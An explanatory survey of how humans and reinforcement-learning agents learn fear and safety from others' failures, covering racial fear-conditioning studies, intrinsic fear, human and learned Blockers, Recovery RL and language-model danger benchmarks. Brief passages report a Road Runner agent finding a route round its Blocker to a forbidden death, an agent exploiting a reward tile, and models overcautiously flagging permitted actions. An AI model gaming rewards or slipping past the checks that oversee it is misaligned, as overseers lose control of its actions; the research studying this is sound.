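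Fear of another group may also be harder to unlearn. Olsson, Ebert, Banaji and Phelps (2005), in *The Role of Social Groups in the Persistence of Learned Fear*, showed Black and White Americans the faces of two Black and two White men. A mild shock followed one face from each pair. After the shocks stopped, participants' skin responses to the face from their own group faded, but their responses to the face from the other group persisted. The difference was smaller in people who had dated members of the other group. Close contact may reduce the bias, or less biased people may be more likely to seek such contact.

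The pattern resembles the persistent fear of snakes that researchers have attributed to evolved preparedness. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning to Fear* reports that Phelps thinks people may instead learn this bias from the stereotypes in their culture. Later experiments fit that explanation better. Navarrete and colleagues (2009) found persistent fear of men from another racial group but not of women. Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009) found that fear of other-race faces disappeared when the experimenters told participants there would be no more shocks, while fear of snakes and spiders persisted. In a Swedish study by Golkar, Björnstjerna and Olsson (2015), White participants showed the bias towards Black faces but not towards Middle Eastern ones, so the original result does not hold for every group that people see as different from their own.

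Lindström, Golkar and Olsson (2015) tested whether such fears affect choices. In one experiment, 48 people chose repeatedly between a face from their own racial group and one from another, and had to learn which face led to fewer shocks. People with above-average racial bias tended to avoid the other group's face, which helped them when that face was the more dangerous choice and hurt them when it was the safer one. Less biased participants did not show this tendency. In the other experiments, pictures of guns had about as strong an effect as pictures of snakes, though evolution cannot have prepared anyone to fear guns.

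Group membership also affects whom people learn from. In *Social learning of fear and safety is determined by the demonstrator's racial group*, Golkar, Castro and Olsson (2015) ran one experiment on learning fear by watching and another on losing it by watching. In both, people learned more from demonstrators of their own racial group than from those of another. People may therefore miss a real danger if only members of another group have suffered from it. They may also keep a groundless fear for longer if the people who could dispel it belong to the group they fear.

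## Machines that had to crash in order to learn, 2016–2018

People can keep a fear they learned from others for years without any evidence for it. By contrast, the learning machines of the mid-2010s usually had to cause a disaster before they could learn to avoid it, and they could later forget what they had learned and cause it again.

The robot on the landing showed the first half of this problem, because the penalty for falling down the stairs did not affect its choices until it fell. By 2016, AI researchers considered safe exploration one of the main practical problems of AI safety, because an agent has to explore to learn what its actions will do, and one bad choice may leave it in a state it cannot escape.

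Engineers could often avoid the problem by hand-coding a safe response. For example, they could make a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground, regardless of its policy. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but nobody can list every possible failure of a machine that runs a power grid. A person could check each risky action instead, but the machine may try too many of them, or act too quickly, for a person to keep up.

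Researchers who described the problem in 2016 pointed out that a little prior knowledge can be enough to avoid a danger. For example, reading a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. A standard reinforcement learner had no comparable way to learn about a danger before encountering it.

### Why a network forgets its disasters

Because the robot on the landing had a separate estimate for every square and move, its low estimate for the fatal move would not change while it learned other things. A machine that sees through a camera faces too many situations to keep a separate estimate for each, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses one neural network to estimate the value of every action in every situation. Training adjusts this shared network using samples from a store of the agent's experiences.

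In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) explain how this leads to relapse. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of it become rare in the training data or disappear. Further training can then change the agent's estimates for the dangerous situation, with little to correct them, until the agent goes back to it. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it disappears from the store along with the experience. Avoidance can therefore weaken these networks' caution by removing the examples that maintain it, even though it preserves groundless fears in people.

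To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and can step left or right by 0.01, with some random slipping. The reward at each turn equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but the player dies if it goes past either end. A good policy is just to step right when below a certain point and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to step right at every position and died as a result.

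### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a second network that only estimates danger. Someone first has to define what counts as a catastrophe, such as losing a life in a game. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the last few situations before it into a danger store and the earlier ones from that attempt into a safe store. The number of situations before each catastrophe that count as dangerous is called the fear radius.

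The second network, F, trains on equal numbers of examples from the two stores. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a catastrophe is within the fear radius. The danger store keeps its examples permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are fairly rare. F can therefore still detect a danger long after the agent last encountered it.

The agent then subtracts this estimate from the target it learns towards. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the target is

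y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the situation it leads to, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ from there, and λ sets how much fear counts.

Suppose the player is at 0.95 and the estimates for stepping left and right are both 30. The reward is 0.95 either way, and the best estimate at both neighbouring positions is also 30. Without fear, both targets are 30.95, so the player has no reason to turn back. Suppose also that F is 0.5 at the higher position and 0.1 at the lower one, and that λ is 40, the value the researchers used in this game. Subtracting λF lowers the target for stepping right by 20, to 10.95, and the target for stepping left by 4, to 26.95. If each estimate moves halfway to its target, the estimate for right falls to about 20.5 and the estimate for left to about 28.5, so the player steps left.

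All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, results depended on the fear radius. With a small radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because F rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers used a radius of 20 instead. Training an ordinary DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not work.

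The researchers also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary agents. In Freeway, they learned to get a chicken across a road, while the ordinary agents never scored in the time allowed. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary agents, so fear did not reliably make agents safer.

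Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, F is accurate, and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, then the agent's average reward falls by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the limit is a negligible 0.005. With λ at 40, it is 0.4, which could be most of the reward. The guarantee is also weak for tasks that must be done close to danger. The researchers' example of a robot barber, which gets more reward for a closer shave, is probably one of these.

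The main limitation of intrinsic fear is that the agent still has to learn from its own catastrophes. The danger store starts empty, so F cannot recognise a danger until some catastrophes have happened. The method therefore addresses forgetting but does not prevent the first crash.

The method could also make agents too cautious. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) later compared it with other methods on six simulated robot tasks in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*. When a robot had to reach a goal among fixed traps, the method had the lowest failure rate but also the lowest reward. They explain that the agent treats every situation shortly before a failure as if it always led to failure, which resembles overgeneralised fear in people. When the traps moved, caution did not help much. The agent failed 70% as often during training as one using the worst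 method, while agents using versions of Hsu and colleagues' own method, which reuses actions that previously got the robot out of danger, failed 5–12% as often.

### A person who blocks the fatal move

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe. In their method, a person sees each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. A catastrophe is anything the person considers unacceptable even during training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

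Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the researchers trained another network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to be overcautious at first, so it blocked many harmless actions, and could then relax it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker took over after about four and a half hours of human work and stayed on permanently.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
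|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow learning, and the protected agents scored much better than agents that received only penalties. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. To prevent a skid on ice, a person must see the danger much earlier.

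This was a step towards borrowed knowledge because the agent didn't have to enter the forbidden zone in Pong to learn about a danger that someone else already understood. The researchers had trained the Blocker while watching one agent, but it also worked for agents of different designs and for one that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered Pong. Four hours of one person's judgment could therefore protect any number of later learners, at least from a danger this simple.

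Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. An early Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent happened on a way to die that the Blocker missed, by running along the top of the screen to the corner and staying there until the coyote caught it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20. An agent that gains reward from a forbidden act will keep trying ways to do it, so a Blocker that has worked for a long time may still fail.

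### Relapse without protection

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether agents needed the protection permanently. A person first blocked all of an agent's catastrophes, and the agent then continued with penalties alone. In Pong, the penalty for entering the forbidden zone was larger than anything the agent could gain in a whole game. The agent mostly avoided the zone but never stopped entering it altogether.

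The agent chose its moves partly at random, so these lapses could have been due to chance. To find out, the researchers counted how often a protected agent tried to enter the zone with randomness on or off and with learning on or off.

| How the agent chose moves | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the move it rated highest | Yes | 0.079 |
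| Partly at random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the move it rated highest | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but turning off learning did, which is good evidence that forgetting caused most of the lapses. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Turning off learning is only a partial solution, because the agent can no longer adapt, and if learning stops at a bad moment, the agent will keep its mistake.

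### The price in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one action, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker must learn from, and ρ is the number of actions the person must review per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

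Collecting examples of danger takes longer when the agent is more careful. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of them, which would take a person at least a year to watch. They concluded that their method would not scale to harder tasks without large savings in human time. They suggested, among other things, building agents that seek out catastrophes early and having people explain why an action is dangerous.

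### What later work changed

Later researchers reduced the amount of watching. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had the agent first learn to predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions. This seems to have given the Blocker a better range of examples. After 500 examples, the Blocker made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 57% when it learned from an ordinary agent. In two small grid worlds, the planning agent had 7 and 22 catastrophes during training, while an ordinary agent with a Blocker had 54 and 157.

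Prediction also made it possible to block actions earlier. In Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Look Before You Leap*, the agent predicts several steps ahead, and the Blocker blocks the action if any predicted step looks catastrophic. This can prevent disasters that would be too late to avoid at the last moment, such as a collision by a puck that turns slowly. The method also borrows from intrinsic fear by subtracting the Blocker's danger estimate from the reward and storing safe and unsafe experiences separately.

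Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained an agent that made most of its mistakes in a learned simulator. People spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena with a cliff edge, and a network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. Others spent ten hours rating predicted scenes, giving low ratings near the edge. This training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary agent, which fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The remaining falls were mistakes by the people exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings with falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe, so it could avoid a disaster that was absent from its recordings. However, the people rating the scenes already knew what a cliff edge was. The agent's caution also meant that it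 collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

*Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) also changed intrinsic fear, training the fear signal on 26 short demonstrations of another agent's behaviour instead of the learner's own deaths. In a simulated street where stepping off the pavement ended the attempt without any penalty, agents with this signal lasted 142 steps on average, compared with 117 without fear, though they rarely reached the goal. Agents with an earlier fear signal that was always on lasted only 44 steps, because it penalised every step and dying early reduced the total penalty. The new method cannot unlearn a stored fear. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a softer version of intrinsic fear that limits a driving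 agent's average fear but allows moments of high fear.

Other researchers used recorded failures to train safety critics, which estimate the chance that an action will lead to a later failure. Others designed agents that ask for help.

Relapse remains a problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a series of tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button, during which it must never tip over a coffee mug. With one widely used safe learning method, violations rose sharply when the arm switched to the button, and again when it returned to the button later, although the rule had not changed. A method that protects the parts of the network important for earlier tasks and penalises violations avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for the first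 method.

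## Training machines on the failures of others, 2016–2026

A machine could avoid much of this trouble by copying an expert who never crashes. In imitation learning, it learns from demonstrations to choose the action the expert chose in each situation. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) suggests that this may be the only workable approach for robots that share a factory floor with people, because nobody can easily define or simulate every way such a robot could injure someone.

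But careful experts stay on the safe path, so their demonstrations show little of what happens off it. The robot on the landing could study a hundred trips along the far wall without learning that the stairs are dangerous or how to get away from the edge if it drifted there.

A robot that copies an expert will probably drift from the demonstrated path, because no copy is perfect. Suppose it slips off the path with probability 0.01 at each step. If it could return immediately, it would spend about one step in 100 off the path. If it cannot return, it has a 63% chance of leaving the path within 100 steps, and on average it spends 37 of those steps in situations the expert never demonstrated. Engineers call this compounding error, because one small mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another.

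Copying also works badly when the surroundings change. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues moved imitating agents from one small grid world to three unfamiliar ones in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In all three new worlds, the agents scored lower than the experts they had copied.

### Learning from failed attempts

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) asked what a robot could learn from a person who tried to do a task and failed. Imitation normally makes the robot's movements as similar as possible to the person's. Here, that would reproduce the mistake, so their methods deliberately avoid repeating it. The title is a pun on "do not". The hole in the donut represents the failed movement, and the dough around it represents the range of alternatives worth trying.

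In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), the same researchers used failures to teach a robot to stand a foam block on end and to launch a ball into a basket. They fitted a statistical model to the demonstrators' positions and velocities. To produce a new movement, the robot repeatedly calculated a velocity for its current position and moved a little.

A failed throw is less informative than a successful one because it rules out only one movement. But a person aiming at a basket usually comes fairly close, so the failure also suggests where to search. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* tested this with a robot learning ping-pong. The robot learned faster from people's failed attempts than from random ones, especially when each stroke had more settings to adjust. With ten possible values per setting, two settings allow 100 different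 strokes and six allow a million, so starting in the right area matters more with six. The robot eventually played more reliably than any of its demonstrators.

These methods search for success close to failure, which makes more sense for a missed throw than for a fall down the stairs, where the best response may be to stay well away. The robot also needs further attempts. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), Grollman and Billard use the failures to give the robot its first policy, which practice or more human help can then improve.

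Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, used failures as well as successes to train machines. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. If only the robots that fall pass along the row of squares beside the stairs, comparing their records with those of robots that cross the landing safely suggests that the row is the problem. Using simulated and real-robot data, Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method learned faster and generalised better than a leading method that used only successes. It helped most when there were few successes to learn from. They also point out that failures are sometimes easier to produce on purpose than successes.

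A comparison like this can pick out the wrong difference. If all the falls in a small set of records happened after dark, the robot might learn to avoid the dark instead of the stairs.

### Inferring a danger from a detour

Experts can reveal a danger by going out of their way to avoid it, even if no one fails. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into a calculation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program starts with a map and a simple goal, such as reaching the door by a short route. It then looks for a hidden constraint, a condition the experts must not violate, that would explain why they don't behave as the goal alone predicts.

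The calculation assumes that experts usually prefer better routes but do not always take the best one. If only distance matters, the probability of a route is

P(route) = exp(−length) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−length) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two routes across a room, one of 4 steps and one of 6. Without a hidden constraint, the chance that an expert takes the longer one is

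exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.119

or about 12%, so one expert's detour is only mildly surprising. If ten experts choose independently and all take the longer route, the chance is 0.119¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 billion. If a constraint forbids the short route, Z contains only the long one, and the chance that all ten take it is 1. The detours are therefore very strong evidence of a constraint, although nobody has been hurt and the records do not show what is wrong with the short route.

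When many routes are possible, the best constraint removes the most probability from routes the experts did not take, without forbidding anything they did. Adding such constraints without limit would forbid everything the experts had not done. Scobee and Sastry's program avoids this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off as a penalty on the size of the set of constraints.

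Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and used earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space to learn how people normally walk there. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every square of the obstacle, but people avoiding the marked squares would be unlikely to enter the rest. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle.

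In a simulated grid world, the program inferred more false constraints when it had few demonstrations or a low threshold for adding constraints. It also missed one real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly any agent would have moved that way even without the ban. Experts' behaviour can reveal a danger only if they would otherwise have had a reason to go near it.

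### A lion that is missing from the simulator

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its method with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, so an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. An agent that trains in a simulator without the lion learns to take the lower bridge and would be eaten in the real world. If it also studies the expert's detour, it can conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even though it doesn't know why.

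Scobee and Sastry's program considers possible constraints one by one, which becomes impractical for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues instead used a neural network that gives each combination of situation and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can within the current constraints. Then the network lowers its numbers for things only the agent does and raises them for things the experts do. An additional term pushes all the numbers towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

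In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and received three points whenever it drove onto a dollar tile. Without constraints, it drove back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert. With the learned constraints, it performed about as well as the expert at the intended task. The method also worked for two simulated running robots, which had to stay out of a region behind their starting point.

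The researchers then gave the constraints from a four-legged robot to a much simpler robot that had to move in a circle and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that agents using them earned less reward than agents that ignored the danger.

### Harmless habits

Suppose that the 4-step route in the earlier example is safe, and that all ten experts take the 6-step route because it passes the coffee machine. If the program assumes that only distance matters, the calculation is the same. The probability that all ten take the longer route is still 6 in 10 billion without a constraint and 1 with a constraint, so the program forbids a safe route. More experts with the same habit would increase the probability it assigns to the mistaken constraint.

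The calculation also treats the experts' choices as independent. If nine of them followed the first, only one choice was independent, and its probability without a constraint was 12%. The volunteers in Lindström and Olsson's experiment on traditions kept copying choice A although neither choice led to a shock, so a record of their choices would be similarly misleading.

The program never forbids anything an expert did, so one expert who takes the short route can correct the mistake. For the same reason, one reckless expert who crosses the lower bridge while the lion is asleep can remove a constraint that the learner needs. Scobee and Sastry consider this a drawback and suggest extending the method to handle constraints that experts occasionally violate. Both their method and that of Anwar and colleagues assume that each action has a predictable result, but the same action can have different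 results on an icy road or near a sleeping lion.

### Crashing on purpose

Recorded accidents provide more direct evidence than detours. Researchers can use them to train a safety critic. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, calculate its estimate of the chance of a later failure with the recursion

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the current situation and a is the action. If s is already a failure, c is 1 and so is Q. Otherwise c is 0, and Q depends on the average estimate for the next situation s′ and the next action a′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to failures further ahead.

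With γ at 0.8, Q is 0.8 one step before a certain collision, 0.64 two steps before and 0.33 five steps before. The critic therefore learns from a recorded crash that the harmless-looking situations leading up to it are also dangerous. This resembles the fear radius in intrinsic fear, except that intrinsic fear treats every situation within the radius as equally dangerous, while Q rises gradually as the collision gets closer.

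Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy proposes an action in pursuit of the reward. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, a recovery policy chooses a safer action instead. One of the navigation tasks uses a threshold of 0.3 and γ = 0.8, so the recovery policy takes control five steps before an otherwise certain collision. Because the task policy does not have to balance reward against safety, it can concentrate on learning the task.

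When the recovery policy overrode the task policy, the researchers recorded the task policy's proposed action together with the result of the recovery. If the training record had listed the recovery policy's action instead, the task policy would never have learned what followed from its own proposal and might have kept making it. Without the researchers' method of recording, the agent rarely completed its task.

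The researchers staged accidents to train the critic before the agent started learning. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling any others, they moved the gripper towards the block and added random jitter when it was close. This produced 20,000 steps of data, 363 of which contained a violation, but 1,000 steps were enough for good performance.

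In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, it achieved three times as many, although the researchers ran each method only three times.

Performance in the block task was much worse without the recordings of staged accidents. It fell much less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning from the agent's new experiences, so most of the useful knowledge about danger came from the recordings.

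The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation, which suggests that the critic failed to detect the danger in time. A human supervisor on call could help with the first problem but would not be called in the second.

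The recordings came from the same robots in the same surroundings. A laboratory can bump a robot into plastic obstacles 649 times, as it did here, but it cannot deliberately cause repeated accidents at a chemical plant. The method can also use accidents from other tasks, so in principle no one needs to stage them, but someone or something must still have had an accident similar enough to the one the agent needs to avoid.

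### Critics that start without records

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, studied what a critic can do if the agent starts with no record of failures. Such a critic will have large gaps in its data, so they trained it to overestimate danger. Training raises its estimates for actions the agent currently prefers and lowers them for actions already on record, which makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. The agent draws up to 100 possible actions until it finds one with an estimated risk below the threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

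In simulated tasks that included walking, pushing a block and avoiding traps, this method cut the catastrophic failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The researchers also proved that, if the threshold tightens at the right rate, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training allows about twice as many failures.

An agent that learns about failure only from its own experience still has to fail sometimes, according to Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Even when they set the permitted probability of failure to zero, quite a few failures occurred because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Halving the number of failures is worthwhile for a company that owns hundreds of robots but does little for a learner that has only one chance.

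### Guides and teachers

One agent can also face dangers so that others do not have to. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) first trains a guide in a controlled setting, such as a simulator, where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives no reward for any particular task and learns to explore widely while avoiding harm. A second agent, the student, then starts on the real task. At first the guide chooses the actions and the student imitates it. The guide's influence fades as the student becomes reliable. The same guide can protect many students with different tasks.

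The researchers proved that a guide that is safe in the controlled setting is also safe in the real one if the controlled setting preserves everything that affects safety. This condition is hard to meet, and the simulator without the lion does not meet it. Their definition of safety limits the average harm per attempt, so it permits a few unsafe actions. This is reasonable for scratches and small bumps but not for fatal accidents.

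In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use an automatic teacher that rescues the student before it gets hurt. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then by running alongside to catch the child, and then with only knee and elbow pads. The teacher has a fixed set of such safeguards and watches one student after another to learn what order to use them in. Each student must stay within a limited number of rescues, so it cannot come to depend on them.

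The student never has a disaster if the safeguards cover every situation that could lead to one. Even in a test where they did not cover every such situation, training was about a thousand times safer than with existing methods. The teacher does not need to know how to do the task, but the designer of the safeguards must know roughly where the danger is. That knowledge is built in from the start, while the teacher learns from successive students how to make learning faster.

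### Watching others in the same world

In all these methods, an engineer collects the records or arranges the teaching. Animals often have to learn from whoever is nearby, and Ndousse and colleagues tested whether agents could do the same. They placed novices in a grid world with experts that were not rewarded for teaching them. Each agent had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order that changed between attempts. The first tile an agent visited always earned 1 point. After that, each correct tile earned another point and each wrong one lost 1.5. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

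After the first tile, a novice that guesses between the other two loses a quarter of a point on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5). Ordinary agents learned to visit one tile and stop, even with experts around them. They failed to learn from the experts because standard training changes an agent's policy in proportion to the reward it receives, so a novice learns almost nothing when an expert does something useful but the novice gets no reward.

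Ndousse and colleagues solved this by also training the novices to predict what they would see next. Doing this well requires a novice to predict what the experts will do, which pushes it to learn from their behaviour even without a reward. Many of the novices then learned to wait while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and to follow once the expert had found the right order. Most scored higher than the experts, although others failed to learn the task at all. They also did well in the three unfamiliar grid worlds when these contained new experts.

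How much agents relied on others depended on the size of the penalty for wrong tiles. With no penalty, they did not come to rely on others. Ndousse and colleagues had penalized wrong tiles for this reason, since animals also depend more on others when learning alone is difficult or unsafe.

These agents incurred penalties themselves before they could learn from the penalties of others. They needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn to watch others, and during many of these they explored on their own and made mistakes. This is a little like the rats that responded to another rat's freezing only after they had been shocked themselves, except that the agents needed far more experience. Once the agents had learned to watch others, they could do so in new surroundings without further training.

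Some agents also became too dependent on experts. After about 500,000 attempts, one that always trained with experts stopped exploring when they were absent. When the researchers made it practise alone three-quarters of the time, it could still both learn from experts and explore alone, and it did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone.

### Recent results and real crashes

More recent work has found other uses for recorded failures but has not clearly improved on Recovery RL at preventing accidents. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) trains a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from recorded failures, and rewards the agent for that difference. This gives the agent frequent feedback in tasks where success is rare. The method performed about as well as existing ones, but it was designed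 to speed up learning rather than to avoid harm. The 2026 study of vicarious conditioning aimed to make agents cautious, but they rarely reached their goal. As of late 2026, the recorded failures of others can make a machine considerably safer when they closely match the danger it faces, but it is still difficult to combine that caution with good performance in unfamiliar surroundings.

Driving is a promising area for this approach because people have already had and investigated many accidents. In 2021 the driverless-car company Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided most of the crashes. Waymo was testing the software rather than training it, but developers can use such tests to find dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. Because the tests are based on human crashes, they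 don't cover mistakes that a driving program might make but a human driver would not.

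## Warnings in words and shared records of failure, 2021–2026

Crash records can teach a machine only about dangers that someone has already met. A spoken warning needs no such record, and the speaker need not have seen anyone get hurt. People told that a coloured square means a shock begin to sweat when they see it, because they already understand the words. A machine trained only on rewards has not learned what the words mean, so engineers had to turn warnings into a form its training could use.

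### From a sentence to a penalty

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, tested written warnings in a small grid world with lava, water and grass. An agent collected objects for points and could see only the squares around it. At the start of each attempt, it received a warning that an online worker had written in their own words. Some set a minimum distance from a hazard, some limited how often the agent could step on it, and some applied only after a certain event, such as a ban on walking on water after walking on grass.

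A network called the interpreter combines the warning with the agent's view. It marks each visible square 1 if it contains something the warning forbids and 0 if not, and it estimates h, the number of violations the warning allows. Each step onto a marked square adds 1 to a predicted cost. The amount that counts against the agent is

excess = max(0, cost − h)

If the warning allows five steps on lava and the agent takes seven, the excess is two. A second network chooses the moves, and it learns to increase reward while keeping the predicted penalty, which comes from the warning rather than the lava, within the limit.

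To test the agent on unfamiliar wording, the researchers kept 197 of the 984 warnings out of training. They also changed the maps and made the key, which had been the most valuable object, subtract points. The agent had to learn this task without any penalties from the environment. It broke the rules less than agents that fed the words and the view into a single network, and in most cases it earned more reward.

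The warnings used new wording for hazards already covered in the interpreter's training. The interpreter had learned what the words meant from the recorded violations of an agent moving at random, so it could not have interpreted a warning about a new hazard such as acid. An agent still had to walk into the lava to produce those records, but the same interpreter could then protect agents with different tasks.

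### Models trained on accounts of accidents

Language models largely removed this first step. They learn by predicting human writing, including accident reports, safety manuals and stories about injuries, so they can connect acid with burns before anyone gives them a task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) used such models to determine, from a written description of the situation, whether an agent had broken a rule, so the agent could learn without receiving a true penalty. But the models sometimes classified risky but permitted actions as violations, which made the agent too cautious.

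Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested how much models know about physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced their first benchmark, ASIMOV, and methods for generating and amending written rules for robots. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based the second version on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. They argued that waiting for robots to cause enough accidents would provide little data and do great harm to people.

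In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from their grandmother's pill case in their mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options and judge how severe it would be. It then judges how an action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk, and how severe the most likely injury would then be. Five people answered the same questions, and the researchers removed scenarios on which the five disagreed, leaving 319.

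GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. Models were less accurate on questions about actions, which a robot would also need to judge to prevent an injury. The top scores were 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for the severity afterwards. Models also did worse with videos than with text. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower with videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, to within half a second, in only 56% of them.

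*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks by 6% in text and 10% in video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a later model that stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear.

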